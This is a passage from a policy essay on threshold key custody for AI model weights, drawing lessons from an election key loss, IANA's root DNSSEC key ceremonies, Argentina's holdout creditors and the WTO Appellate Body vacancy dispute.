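These methods all depend on copies staying with their intended holders, and Benaloh and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they will. If a trustee loses a key, the public is more likely to blame the organiser and the software supplier than a citizen who volunteered. Both therefore have a strong incentive to obtain copies of all the keys, even if they have no interest in reading votes. An AI developer would have an even stronger incentive, because in a lockout it would lose a model worth far more than an association's ballot. Outside keyholders should be suspicious if a developer offers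 to look after spare copies of their shares.

A true threshold scheme avoids copying whole keys but is harder to set up. In the usual design, each trustee generates a key, splits it among the others using a method like Shamir's, and publishes values that let the recipients check their pieces. The trustees must either meet all at once or return for several rounds, and they need secure channels between them. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the code becomes so much longer that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing it during a ceremony.

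The extra complexity can also hide serious flaws. Benaloh and colleagues show that one published threshold protocol for elections is insecure when most of the trustees are dishonest. In their 3-of-3 example, two conspirators wait for the honest trustee to publish values, then choose their own based on them. The honest trustee's checks all pass, but the conspirators already know the complete secret key and can decrypt everything alone. Requiring each trustee to prove that they know the secrets behind their published values prevents this. The flaw matters most for high thresholds, since under a 2-of-3 rule two conspirators can decrypt everything anyway.

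If the keyholders for model weights generate their key together in this way, no whole copy ever exists, so outsiders don't have to trust a developer to create the key, divide it and then destroy the original. The developer can use the keyholders' public key to encrypt the data key that protects the weights, but it still has to destroy its own copy of the data key and any unencrypted weights.

Benaloh and colleagues suggest replacing human trustees with several protected devices, each holding a share and logging every decryption. The devices could generate new shares when one fails, which would handle accidents like the association's. But they would decrypt whatever an administrator submitted, and the log would reveal misuse only afterwards. The devices are therefore a poor substitute for human keyholders if the aim is to stop a chief executive from unlocking a model.

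### How far the comparison goes for weights

An election is unusually easy to repeat. The members still knew whom they preferred, and the association already had a list of voters and candidates. The failure meant another month of voting, more work for some volunteers and a good deal of embarrassment. A developer locked out of its only copy of a model's weights can't recover them by repeating a vote, and a retrained model might behave slightly differently.

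The original 3-of-3 rule is easier to defend for the association than it would be for an AI developer. The association could reasonably lean towards secrecy, because the lost count was only a temporary problem, while members could never make exposed votes secret again. For an AI developer, theft of the weights and lockout from them can both be permanent.

The association could also replace its trustee by starting again with new keys. Abdalla could not have completed the first count, because nobody could replace Yung's key. A developer using a 3-of-3 rule would be in the same position after losing one share. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two keyholders could reissue the shares if they noticed the loss before a second share was lost. They would probably need to do this more than once, because weights could stay in custody for years, while an election key is needed for only a month or two.

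The 2025 case is evidence only about accidents, because no trustee refused to cooperate or was captured. However, the public election page, which showed two contributions and a third missing, would have looked the same after a refusal. A trustee who disliked the likely result could force a new vote under a 3-of-3 rule by claiming to have lost a key. This would work under a 2-of-3 rule only if a second trustee's key was also missing.

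## The key that signs the internet's root zone: spare shares and a safe that can be drilled

The IACR could not have recovered the lost result, because no other copy of the missing key existed. The organisation that manages the root zone's signing key needs outside keyholders for routine use, but it stores their credentials in a safe in its own building and has written instructions for drilling the safe open in an emergency.

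The key protects the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name such as example.org into a numerical address. The root zone is the top level of this directory and lists where to find .com, .org and every country's domain. Since 2010 it has carried digital signatures that let computers detect forged entries. Verisign, an American company, signs the zone every day with its own key, and the root key-signing key ("root key" from here on) is used to sign Verisign's key. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, keep a copy of the public half of the root key. Those that check signatures rely on this copy to verify signatures throughout the directory.

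Lockout would be as serious as theft. If nobody could use the root key, the existing signatures would eventually expire and these resolvers would start rejecting correct entries. The *Minutes* (2020) of a board meeting at ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, call this "a widespread catastrophic failure of the DNS".

### Who has to be in the room

An affiliate of ICANN operates the key under the name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. It keeps copies of the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony in which they use the key.

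Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), each site has seven Crypto Officers, and using the signing key takes three of them. The officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who don't work for IANA, ICANN or Verisign. Each has a metal key to a deposit box inside a safe at the site, rather than a share of the signing key. The box contains a smart card that helps to activate the module. The card's PIN, 11223344, adds no protection because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes it.

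Staff control the remaining steps. An administrator and a witness must enter the safe room together. Another employee knows the combination to the safe for the modules, and a fourth knows the combination to the safe for the deposit boxes. With three officers, that makes at least seven people.

A separate group of seven volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, serves both sites. Each holds a share of the key that encrypts the backups of the root key, and any five can rebuild that encrypting key. They keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places, while the backups stay in IANA's safes, so neither the volunteers nor the staff can restore a backup alone. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. IANA should therefore learn of a lost share within about a year, whereas the IACR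 learned of its loss only when it needed the share. No contract obliges either group of volunteers to do its job.

IANA says it chose these combinations so that, if 5% of the trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to collude would be below one in a million. If each staff role has two people, the minimum, the chance that a given role includes at least one dishonest person is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and the chance that all four roles do is 0.0975⁴, or about 1 in 11,000. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 266. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1 in 2.9 million for each site, which is below IANA's limit.

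Restoring a backup takes five of the seven recovery holders and people from three staff roles. On the same assumptions, the chance that enough of them are dishonest to misuse a backup is about 1 in 180 million. The recovery path is therefore harder to abuse than the routine one, which would not be true if one administrator controlled the backup key. It is also easier to block, since three recovery holders can prevent a restoration, while stopping routine use at one site takes five officers. This trade-off is sensible because IANA should rarely need the recovery path.

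### The jammed safe of February 2020

IANA had scheduled a ceremony in El Segundo for 12 February 2020 to produce the signatures for April to June. The day before, a team went to replace the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing them. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers who had travelled there, reports that the first replacement went smoothly. The old lock on the second safe then failed, and the team could not open the safe.

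Kim Davies, who ran the operator, IANA, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. Staff could not see inside, and they first had to consider whether the employee with the combination had misremembered it or fumbled the dial. After a reader of Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) asked why staff had been opening safes by themselves, Davies commented that officers were there to watch the work.

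IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the delay on 12 February and named Culpeper as a possible alternative site. A locksmith started drilling on Friday 14 February. The job was supposed to take a few hours but took about 20 over two days, partly because the drilling set off the lock's defences against burglars. The ceremony took place on the evening of Saturday 15 February.

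No keyholder had lost anything or refused to help. The recovery shares were no use, because they replace a lost key and this one was intact behind a steel door. The difficulty was keeping a quorum in town, because officers had flown in for two days at most. IANA was lucky to find three who could stay longer. Otherwise it would have had to move the work to Culpeper or bring officers back later. It had time to do either, since the new signatures were for a quarter that began more than six weeks after the ceremony.

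### Signing through the pandemic

The next ceremony was planned for 23 April 2020 in Culpeper, but few of the officers could travel. IANA had chosen them from around the world to make collusion harder. Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a threat that affects all the officers at once. In February, a reader of Schneier's post had asked what would happen if the United States, which hosts both sites, imposed a broad travel ban.

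ICANN's board approved a plan on 16 April with four options, in order of preference:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Find a date when the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States could all attend.
3. Hold it in El Segundo with local staff only.
4. Stop signing the root zone, and ask resolver operators everywhere to turn off signature checking.

Under the plan, the head of IANA could move to the second option, ICANN's president could move to the third, and only the board could move to the fourth.

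IANA used the third option. Four officers each sent their credentials to a different employee in the Los Angeles area. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that seven people were in the facility, and Davies's slides show that all were staff. The officers followed the ceremony on a private video call and could interrupt.

This was closer to voting by proxy than to an override, because the officers agreed to it. But an officer who objects over a video call can't leave with the key, as one in the room could. Some engineers disliked the plan for that reason. Myasoedov (2020) warned on a public mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, another discussion, one participant asked how anyone could prove that nothing bad happened after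 the cameras were turned off, while staff still had the keys. Numbered seals on the locks would help, but the same staff would sign the seals.

The other change was to sign further ahead. A ceremony normally produces three months' worth of signatures, but this one produced nine months' worth, from July 2020 to March 2021. IANA stored the later ones and gave them to Verisign a quarter at a time. Pavez (2020), the manager responsible, announced the last handover on 16 November. On 11 February 2021, IANA signed another nine months' worth, enough for the rest of 2021 (Pavez, 2021, *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer*), so two ceremonies covered a period that would normally have needed six.

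IANA had designed its sites so that staff could run a ceremony alone in a disaster, but Davies acknowledges that nobody had properly defined what would count as one. The committee that revised the rules on 6 April, 17 days before the ceremony, consisted of representatives of IANA's operator and ICANN. The changes seem reasonable, and IANA consulted the officers, its auditor and several technical groups. Still, the organisation that wanted access set the conditions for it, and did so after the emergency had begun, which outside keyholders for a model should not accept.

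### The disaster procedure, case by case

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (version 3.8, 3 October 2025) builds on that experience. The table groups the procedure's main cases.

| What has gone wrong | What IANA does | Does it need the outside keyholders? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers cannot attend, but a site is open | Postpones if there is time. Otherwise it asks officers to send their keys or drills their boxes, then signs with the existing key | No |
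| Both sites are out of reach | Creates a temporary key in a module somewhere else | No |
| A long disruption looks likely | Produces extra signatures at the next ceremony, with senior management's approval | Normally three officers |
| Someone has stolen the key or worked it out | Destroys the old key if possible and creates a new one, drilling the boxes if officers cannot attend | No |
| Every module has failed, but a backup and enough recovery holders are available | Rebuilds the old key from the backup | Five recovery holders |
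| Every module has failed, and the backup or the recovery holders are unavailable | Creates a new key | No |

Officers who send their keys can use couriers and tamper-evident packaging. When IANA drills a box or creates a key under this procedure, staff must film the event and sign statements about it. Once the officers can travel again, IANA holds an extra ceremony to restore normal control. If it drilled their boxes, it gives them new keys.

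The procedure has 13 branches, counting every variation. IANA creates a new key in ten of them and uses the spare shares in only one. The spare shares matter less than their elaborate custody suggests, because IANA can usually manage without the old key. In 2020 Davies listed the shares' value for disaster recovery among the questions IANA planned to evaluate.

A recovery path that opens whenever a quorum fails to form can be used to override a refusal. The procedure covers officers who "are unavailable" and doesn't distinguish between one who is ill and one who refuses to come. If five of the seven officers at a site stayed away because they thought a request was improper, IANA could move the ceremony to the other site. If the officers there also stayed away, and the signatures were close to expiring, the procedure would let staff start drilling the safe.

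Davies mentions two earlier occasions when IANA drilled deposit boxes, both belonging to officers who were resigning, but no case where it drilled one over an officer's objection. It is therefore unclear how the technical community would react if IANA did that.

### An override that everyone can see

IANA can physically get past all its outside keyholders, because the officers' cards are in its safes and the PIN is public. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) leaves the same internal committee to decide whether an emergency justifies special measures. If staff drill the boxes, the officers' honesty no longer matters, and the chance of finding enough dishonest people at a site rises from 1 in 2.9 million to 1 in 11,000. The real chance may be higher, because that figure assumes staff act independently and they largely answer to the same management.

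The remaining restraint is that staff would find it very hard to do this unnoticed. An administrator and a witness must attend any forced opening, check the contents and sign the log. Slides published by RIPE NCC (2020), the European registry for internet addresses, mention seismic sensors on a safe, which drilling would presumably set off. The officers' cards are in numbered tamper-evident bags, so an officer might notice a replaced bag at the next ceremony. An outside accounting firm audits the operation every year.

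IANA also publishes a lot of material. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes camera footage and an annotated script of maintenance on a safe. Even in a disaster, IANA's practice statement allows departures from normal controls only where signing requires them. Management must approve and document any departures and tell others about them.

Davies explains the reasoning: "undetected access is what we are primarily designing against". If IANA detects an intrusion, it can replace the key.

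This works well against a few dishonest employees or an honest operator tempted to cut corners, but less well if the organisation itself wants to hide something. A film of a proper ceremony does not prove that no improper one took place on another day, and the people who would do the drilling also run the cameras and keep the logs. The engineers had reason to worry about what happened after the cameras were off. Sensors that reported directly to the officers, or cameras run by another organisation, would provide stronger evidence.

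### When being seen is enough

The risk of exposure deters an operator that would lose more from being caught than it would gain from misuse, provided that other people can still limit the damage. ICANN is such an operator, because its signatures are useful only while the people who run resolvers trust it. Someone who misused the root key could forge entries for users whose traffic they could intercept. That would be serious, but IANA could withdraw the key once it found out.

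Resolver operators are a further check on IANA. If IANA loses the old key and creates a new one, operators generally have to install the replacement themselves, so IANA can't make them accept a key they distrust, even though it can bypass its fourteen officers.

A developer that forced its way past the keyholders of a model would face no such check, because the weights run on any suitable computer without anyone else's approval. Whether exposure is enough depends on what happens after the weights are unlocked. Suppose a hospital network relies on a model, the machines fail and too few keyholders answer the phone. If the developer publicly breaks in and restarts the same model under the usual monitoring, even a wrong decision to break in does limited harm. The keyholders can investigate the next day and impose any penalty the custody agreement provides.

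But if someone uses the same opening to copy the weights, the footage only helps to identify the culprit, because nobody can reliably take back every copy. Exposure is also a poor defence against a coup, a threat that motivates much of the interest in split keys. Conspirators who expect to control the courts and the police have little reason to fear an audit. If the model does classified work, the government may also forbid publishing any record.

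An override that people can see happening is safer than one they can only review later. The locksmith in El Segundo needed 20 hours to drill the safe, which was long enough for an outsider to object. That delay was accidental, and a deposit box would probably be much quicker to drill. A custody scheme for weights could deliberately delay an override and alert every keyholder when the delay starts. Someone would still need the authority to stop the override during the delay, such as a court or a standing council like the one that holds emergency powers on the Arbitrum network.

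IANA can drill for the officers' cards only because they are in its own safes. A developer could likewise drill for shares of a model's key kept in boxes in its vault, but not for shares that keyholders had taken home. It could truthfully describe both arrangements as 3-of-7, so keyholders should ask where the shares will be. The root key uses both, with the officers' cards inside IANA's safes and the recovery shares outside them.

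### A replacement key does not replace the weights

If the root key is lost, IANA will notice no later than the next ceremony, when Verisign will still have at least 33 days of signatures left. IANA promises to publish a new key within 48 hours and to give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. That adds up to 32 days, which leaves one day to spare in the worst case.

Replacing the key is still disruptive, because a resolver that checks signatures stops working if its operator misses the change. A lost key is in one respect harder to deal with than a stolen one, because IANA has to sign with the old key to revoke it. Without it, resolvers can't update automatically, and their operators must make the change by hand.

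IANA does planned replacements much more slowly. The first was in 2018, according to *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026). CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes the second as a multi-year process due to finish in October 2026.

Replacing a key that protects model weights helps in fewer situations than replacing the root key. A developer can encrypt the data key under a new key and issue new shares only while a quorum still works. After a lockout, a new key cannot open files encrypted under the old one. After a theft, changing the key protects the developer's own copy but has no effect on the thief's. Stolen weights keep working, whereas a stolen root key becomes almost useless once resolvers stop accepting it. The stolen weights may matter less once better models are widely available, but that could take years, during which a thief can do a lot of harm.

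IANA can accept some risk of forced entry and of losing its key because it can limit the damage from either by replacing the key. A developer has less room for error, because it must prevent copying rather than just detect it, and its spare shares must work. IANA would seldom need its 5-of-7 recovery group, but such a group could be the most important part of a scheme for weights.

### Approving work in advance

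IANA can keep the root key in a safe for most of the year because it knows in advance what the key must sign. It divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days and, at one ceremony, signs the sets of keys that Verisign will publish in all nine. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so signatures for consecutive slots overlap. The key then goes back into the safe, and Verisign can operate alone for the whole quarter. Each ceremony must take place at least 33 days before its quarter begins, so a jammed safe can delay a ceremony without causing an outage.

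Model weights can't be unlocked in advance in quite this way. A signature made in February can still be used in June without the key that made it, and it approves only one set of keys for particular dates. But a machine that starts a model in June needs the decrypted weights then, and a ceremony can't decrypt them earlier without leaving usable weights, or a usable key, somewhere in the meantime.

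Keyholders could approve specified uses in advance. Key-release services like the one NVIDIA describes already compare a machine's software and processors with a list of approved values. A quorum could sign such a list with an expiry date, and a hardware security module could then release the data key to any machine that matched. If the list were valid for 90 days, the developer could restart the same model during that time, with the same monitoring and in the same data centre, without contacting the keyholders. Copying the weights elsewhere, training them further or removing the monitoring would still need new approval from the quorum.

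This would remove most of the danger from short absences and disputes. If the keyholders met to renew the approval 30 days before it expired, the developer would have a month to find a missing keyholder or settle an argument while the model could still restart. But unlike signing ahead with the root key, this approach requires the module to be able to release the data key throughout the approval period, so anyone who could break into the module, or trick it into accepting the wrong machine, would not need the quorum.

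Advance approval also delays refusal. If keyholders discovered a plot the day after approving 90 days of restarts, they would have to wait 89 days for the approval to lapse. IANA reduced a similar risk in 2020 by holding back the later signatures. But IANA stored the signatures itself, so the officers could not have withheld them if they had changed their minds. Keyholders for a model would need a way to cancel their approval.

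A fair rule would let any group of keyholders large enough to block an approval also cancel one. In a 3-of-5 scheme, that means any three keyholders. They could have refused the approval in the first place, so the rule gives nobody a new veto. The module would have to check regularly for cancellations and stop releasing the key if it could not receive them. Otherwise, an insider could keep using a cancelled approval by unplugging a cable.

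Some requests will always be hard to approve ahead of time. A security patch, for example, can't go on the list until someone has written it. For urgent repairs, the developer would still need to reach a quorum quickly, or keyholders would have to let a smaller group approve patches. That group could change the software that handles the decrypted weights, so it would need almost as much protection as the quorum.

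## Parties who refuse consent: Argentina's creditors and the WTO Appellate Body

Someone whose consent is essential can demand something in return for it. Nobody did so in the IACR's election or IANA's safe room, and the best-documented examples come from finance and trade. Some of Argentina's creditors held out for more than a decade to get more money. The United States has kept the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from functioning since 2019 by refusing to let other governments fill its seats.

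### What a veto is worth

Suppose a developer would gain $100 from unlocking a model, and all five keyholders must consent. Each can block the deal, so each can demand up to $100. If four agree for nothing, the fifth can ask for $99 and the developer still gains $1 by paying. But if two keyholders insist on $60 each, the total exceeds the gain and the deal collapses, although everyone could have profited from it. The last to agree is in the strongest position, so each keyholder also has a reason to wait.

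Now suppose that any four consents are enough. A keyholder who demands 99 gets nothing, because the developer goes to the other four. If one of those four then asks for 10, the developer can go back to the first, who would rather have 5 than nothing. This competition pushes the price down towards what the work costs the keyholders.

A supermajority rule makes holding out harder but not impossible. Two keyholders who refuse together can still demand up to 100 between them, because the other three are too few to unlock the weights. But the two have to find each other, agree on a price and trust each other not to settle separately.

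### How Argentina's holdouts got a veto

Argentina defaulted in December 2001 on bonds with a principal of $81.8 billion, then the largest default by any government. According to the US Congressional Research Service, Argentina abandoned negotiations in 2005 and made its creditors a take-it-or-leave-it offer of new bonds. Creditors exchanged $62.3 billion of the old bonds, or 76%. A second exchange in 2010 added $12.4 billion, bringing the total to 91.3%. Both deals paid roughly 30 cents on the dollar, according to Fortune (2016). Creditors holding $6.8 billion of principal refused both offers.

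A bankrupt company can ask a court to impose a deal that most of its creditors accept, but countries have no such court. LatinNews' *Settling with the holdout creditors* explains that most of Argentina's bonds also lacked a clause letting a majority of bondholders bind the rest. Every bondholder who refused a deal therefore kept a legal claim to the full amount plus interest.

For years this claim had little practical value. Argentina did not need the holdouts' consent to pay the creditors who had accepted, so it paid them. The holdouts sued, but a timeline in Makoff's *Argentina's Debt Saga 2001-2016* (2024) describes their attempts to seize Argentine property between 2005 and 2010 as failures.

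In October 2010 several funds led by NML Capital, part of the American investment firm Elliott, made a new argument in New York, based on a *pari passu* ("on an equal footing") clause in their bonds. The clause promised that Argentina would rank the bonds equally with its other debts. According to a bill the government later sent to Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2016), the funds argued that Argentina broke this promise whenever it paid the new bonds and not theirs.

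Judge Thomas Griesa agreed. He ordered Argentina not to pay the creditors who had accepted the exchanges unless it also paid the holdouts. The order took effect in June 2014, after the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina had the money for its regular payments but could not legally make them because it refused to pay the holdouts, so it defaulted again.

Part of the reason was that Argentina had promised the creditors who accepted that they could claim the same terms if it voluntarily gave anyone a better deal before the end of 2014. This had reassured people who were afraid of signing too early. But Argentina now feared that paying the last few creditors in full would oblige it to pay all the others in full, which it could not afford.

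Argentina's new president, Mauricio Macri, settled with the holdouts in 2016. The Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end debt saga* reports that Argentina borrowed $16.5 billion, mostly to pay them. It paid $9.3 billion to the funds that had sued and expected the total to reach about $10.5 billion. Griesa lifted his order in April, so payments to the other creditors could resume. By Makoff's count, Argentina had now settled 99% of the debt. Guzman, who studied the whole restructuring, notes that it took almost 15 years.

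Holding out seems to have paid well. Cruces and Samples (2016) calculated that the 2005 offer had come to be worth about half of what creditors with 2008 judgments could claim. They also warned that settling with NML would leave Argentina facing "the tyranny of the next litigant" while the court orders remained in force. Each remaining creditor could use the same threat, knowing it had worked.

Argentina's debt exchanges had gone through without the holdouts, who had no veto until a court gave them one. Creditors with about 8% of the original principal then blocked payments to creditors with 91%. An outvoted keyholder could try something similar by asking a judge to forbid the others from unlocking a model until a dispute is over. A 3-of-5 rule does not help a developer if the other four keyholders are under a court order not to use their shares. A custody agreement could reduce the risk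 by sending disputes to fast arbitration, but a court might not feel bound by the agreement if public safety were at stake.

Argentina's promise to its early signers also shows a risk of paying for consent. If a developer pays one keyholder to agree, the others will soon ask for payment too, whether or not their contracts entitle them to equal treatment. The safest rule is probably to pay keyholders a fixed fee, whatever they decide, and ban any other payment.

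### Letting a supermajority bind the rest

Economists had a remedy for holdouts well before 2014. This was the collective action clause, a term in a bond contract that lets a large majority of creditors accept new terms on behalf of everyone. According to Niepelt's *Pari Passu and Collective Action Clauses*, the New York rulings made holding out more likely to succeed, so better clauses became urgent.

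In August 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body for the bond industry, published model clauses with three voting methods. Governments usually borrow through many separate series of bonds, and the methods differ mainly in whether they count the series together. The last column shows how large a holding can block a deal in an imaginary country with 20 series of $1 billion each.

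| Voting method | Approval needed, by principal | Holding needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Each series votes separately | 75% of the series | Just over $250 million, which keeps one series out |
| Two-part vote | Two thirds of all the series together, and more than half of each | $500 million in one series, which keeps that series out |
| Single vote | 75% of all the series together, with the same offer to everyone | Just over $5 billion |

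When each series votes separately, a fund can buy a quarter of one small series. A single vote across all series makes that strategy 20 times as expensive in this example.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, supported the reform in October 2014 and also backed changes to the *pari passu* clause. The IMF (2014) reports that the proposals followed 18 months of discussions with investors and governments. But the IMF's *Strengthening the Contractual Framework to Address Collective Action Problems* (2014) acknowledges that the IMF could only help borrowers and their creditors to agree, because they decide what goes into a bond.

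This is why the clauses did not help with the bonds on which Argentina defaulted in 2001. By the time Argentina needed them, adding them would have required the consent of the same creditors who were refusing. Keyholders should likewise agree on a threshold at the start, when none of them knows who will want to block what.

Argentina defaulted again in May 2020, this time on bonds with collective action clauses of various kinds. By September it had restructured about 99% of the eligible foreign-law bonds. This took a few months, compared with 15 years for the earlier dispute, but the clauses explain only part of the improvement because the creditors and the terms were also different.

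The main objection to these clauses is that a majority can impose bad terms. Speculators who bought bonds at 20 cents on the dollar profit if the government offers 30. A pension fund that paid full price loses most of its money, and the speculators can outvote it. A government might also get banks it controls to buy its bonds and vote for a low offer.

Defenders reply that the model clauses limit such abuses. Bonds that the government owns or controls don't count in the vote. In a single vote every creditor must get the same offer, so the majority can't impose losses on the minority without accepting the same terms. These protections help, but speculators still have an advantage, since the same offer can be a profit for one creditor and a heavy loss for another. Disputes about fairness also continued in 2020, when bondholders accused Argentina of planning to choose which series to count together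 after seeing the votes. Argentina agreed to limits on that tactic.

### How one government stopped the WTO's appeals

The WTO has 166 members and a court-like system for their trade disputes. A panel of experts rules first, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), the Appellate Body has seven members with four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them hear each case.

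The Appellate Body works like a 3-of-7 key scheme, so five of its seven members would have to refuse to stop it. But the WTO's member governments fill the seats by consensus, so a single government can keep a seat empty by objecting. Vidigal writes in *Loophole or Fire Alarm?* (2021) that one member can "single-handedly derail" the WTO by obstructing appointments.

The United States began to use this power under President Obama. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, describe how his administration opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014 and blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016, although governments later filled that seat. The first Trump administration blocked every candidate. By October 2017 two seats were empty and a third was about to be (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). Two of the last three members finished their terms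 on 10 December 2019, leaving the Appellate Body without the three members it needed. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

The United States did not have to interfere in any appeal to achieve this. It only had to wait for terms to expire.

An empty Appellate Body also lets a losing government block the original ruling. Under the treaty, the WTO can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body with no members stays pending indefinitely. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void". *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (Pan, 2025) counts 31 pending cases. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States added another in February 2026, when it lost a case about clean-energy tax credits and appealed to the body it was keeping empty. The European Union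 had done the same in November 2025 in a dispute with Indonesia, after repeatedly inviting Indonesia to agree on another form of appeal (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026).

One government's veto over appointments therefore let any losing government block a ruling against it. Losing governments had the same power under the system that the WTO replaced in 1995, and the WTO's founders had meant to abolish it.

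### The American objections

The United States has a serious case against the Appellate Body. The treaty says that in appeals "in no case shall the proceedings exceed 90 days", but the Appellate Body often took longer. In 2011 it began doing so without first getting the agreement of the governments involved. It also let its own members finish their cases after their terms had ended, under a rule it had written itself.

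The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) adds that the Appellate Body reviewed facts when it had authority only over law, gave opinions on questions nobody needed answered, and expected panels to follow its earlier decisions. The report's most important complaint is that the Appellate Body invented obligations, binding the United States to rules that Congress never approved. For example, the Appellate Body prohibited a method that the United States used to calculate how far foreign companies were selling below a fair price. It also defined "public body" in a way that, according to the report, makes it harder to act against subsidies from state-owned companies.

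Hart and Murrill note that some other governments shared these concerns, and that the United States complained even about decisions in its favour, which suggests it was not objecting only because it had lost cases. The Appellate Body's defenders reply that cases were complicated, staff were few and the treaty's wording is often vague. The American reading of the treaty's deadline seems hard to dispute. Trade lawyers still disagree about whether the Appellate Body invented obligations or interpreted unclear ones.

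It is less clear what would persuade the United States to lift its veto. It showed no interest in amendments that other governments proposed in 2018, and it rejected a draft decision on the Appellate Body's last working day in December 2019. In 2024 it questioned whether the system needed an appeal stage. In the USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it told other members to consider whether a reformed system was possible before any talks could be productive. If the United States prefers to have no appeals court, no concession may be enough to win its consent, whereas a holdout who wants money can be paid.

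### The interim arrangement

In April 2020, other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under a separate part of the treaty that allows arbitration. Pelc counts 16 founders. Three arbitrators hear each appeal, and The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that they are drawn at random from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement covered 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade. China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union take part.

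The MPIA works only between governments that have joined it, and the United States has not. A government outside it can still block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to hear appeals for years.

According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a summary of a meeting on 24 November, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed to start filling the Appellate Body's vacant seats. It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. Members are still discussing reform, including a plan to make panel rulings final, which would end appeals.

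Those 132 governments are about 80% of the membership. Pan argues that if negotiations fail, they could appoint some of the Appellate Body's seven members by majority vote in the WTO's General Council. *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority* (Vidigal 2020) argued against earlier versions of this idea, saying that WTO rules don't allow it and that it would undermine the rule of law. Governments have also been reluctant to hold a vote because it would set a precedent that others could use against them, and because the United States might respond by trying to block the Appellate Body's budget. Unless a custody agreement makes clear who can override a veto, even a large majority of keyholders may hesitate in the same way.

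The keyholders of a model would also have no equivalent of the interim arrangement, which let willing governments hire new judges and carry on without the United States. If the willing keyholders are one share short, they cannot unlock the weights.

### Filling empty seats automatically

Suppose one keyholder leaves a 3-of-5 scheme each year and their share goes out of use. Someone with a veto over replacements can refuse every candidate, perhaps for plausible reasons. After two years, each of the three remaining keyholders can block access, as with lost shares, and after three years nobody can unlock the model. The person who vetoed the replacements never had to refuse a request for access, and might not even be a keyholder.

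The WTO treaty has a better rule for lower-level panels. If the two sides can't agree on the panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them, and the chair must announce the panel within 10 days of the request. Disagreement therefore delays a panel by about a month at most. Governments could have written a similar rule for the Appellate Body but left its vacancies to consensus.

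Keyholders could adopt a deadline of this kind, or each could have a deputy whom everyone approves at the start and who takes over without a vote. The risk with both methods is that someone who can appoint three keyholders in a 3-of-5 scheme may be able to choose a quorum that does what they want. It would be safer for different institutions to fill different seats, and for the developer to fill none of them.

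A newly appointed keyholder also needs a share of the key, which only a working quorum can issue. The Appellate Body could start work soon after governments agreed on new members, even after seven years, but new appointments can't recover a key once fewer keyholders remain than the threshold requires. A 3-of-5 scheme should therefore replace the first keyholder who leaves rather than wait until only three remain.

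Key shares have an advantage over seats on the WTO Appellate Body, because an old share keeps working until the other keyholders replace it, while a judge's authority ends on a fixed date. The agreement can require departing keyholders to keep their shares until their successors have working ones. This rule should be in the original agreement, since the United States objected strongly when the Appellate Body itself allowed its former members to continue serving.

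### When the refusal is right

Creditors who reject a deal mainly want more money, and if a majority wrongly overrides them, a court can in principle compensate them. A keyholder may refuse because the proposed use of the model is wrong, and if that use is a coup, no payment would undo it. Keyholders also lack the creditors' best protection against a selfish majority, which is that creditors who vote for a bad offer have to accept it themselves. Keyholders who approve a misuse may lose nothing, or may even profit from it.

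A rule that lets four keyholders override a fifth applies whether the fifth wants a bribe or has discovered a plot. But if two or more keyholders refuse, the others cannot override them. The table is based on illustrative assumptions about five keyholders who decide independently. When a request is proper, each has a 5% chance of holding out for money. When a request is improper, each has an 80% chance of recognising this and refusing if the misuse is fairly obvious, and a 40% chance if it is well hidden.

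| Rule | Proper request blocked by holdouts | Obvious misuse blocked | Hidden misuse blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 22.6% | 99.97% | 92% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 99.3% | 66% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 94% | 32% |

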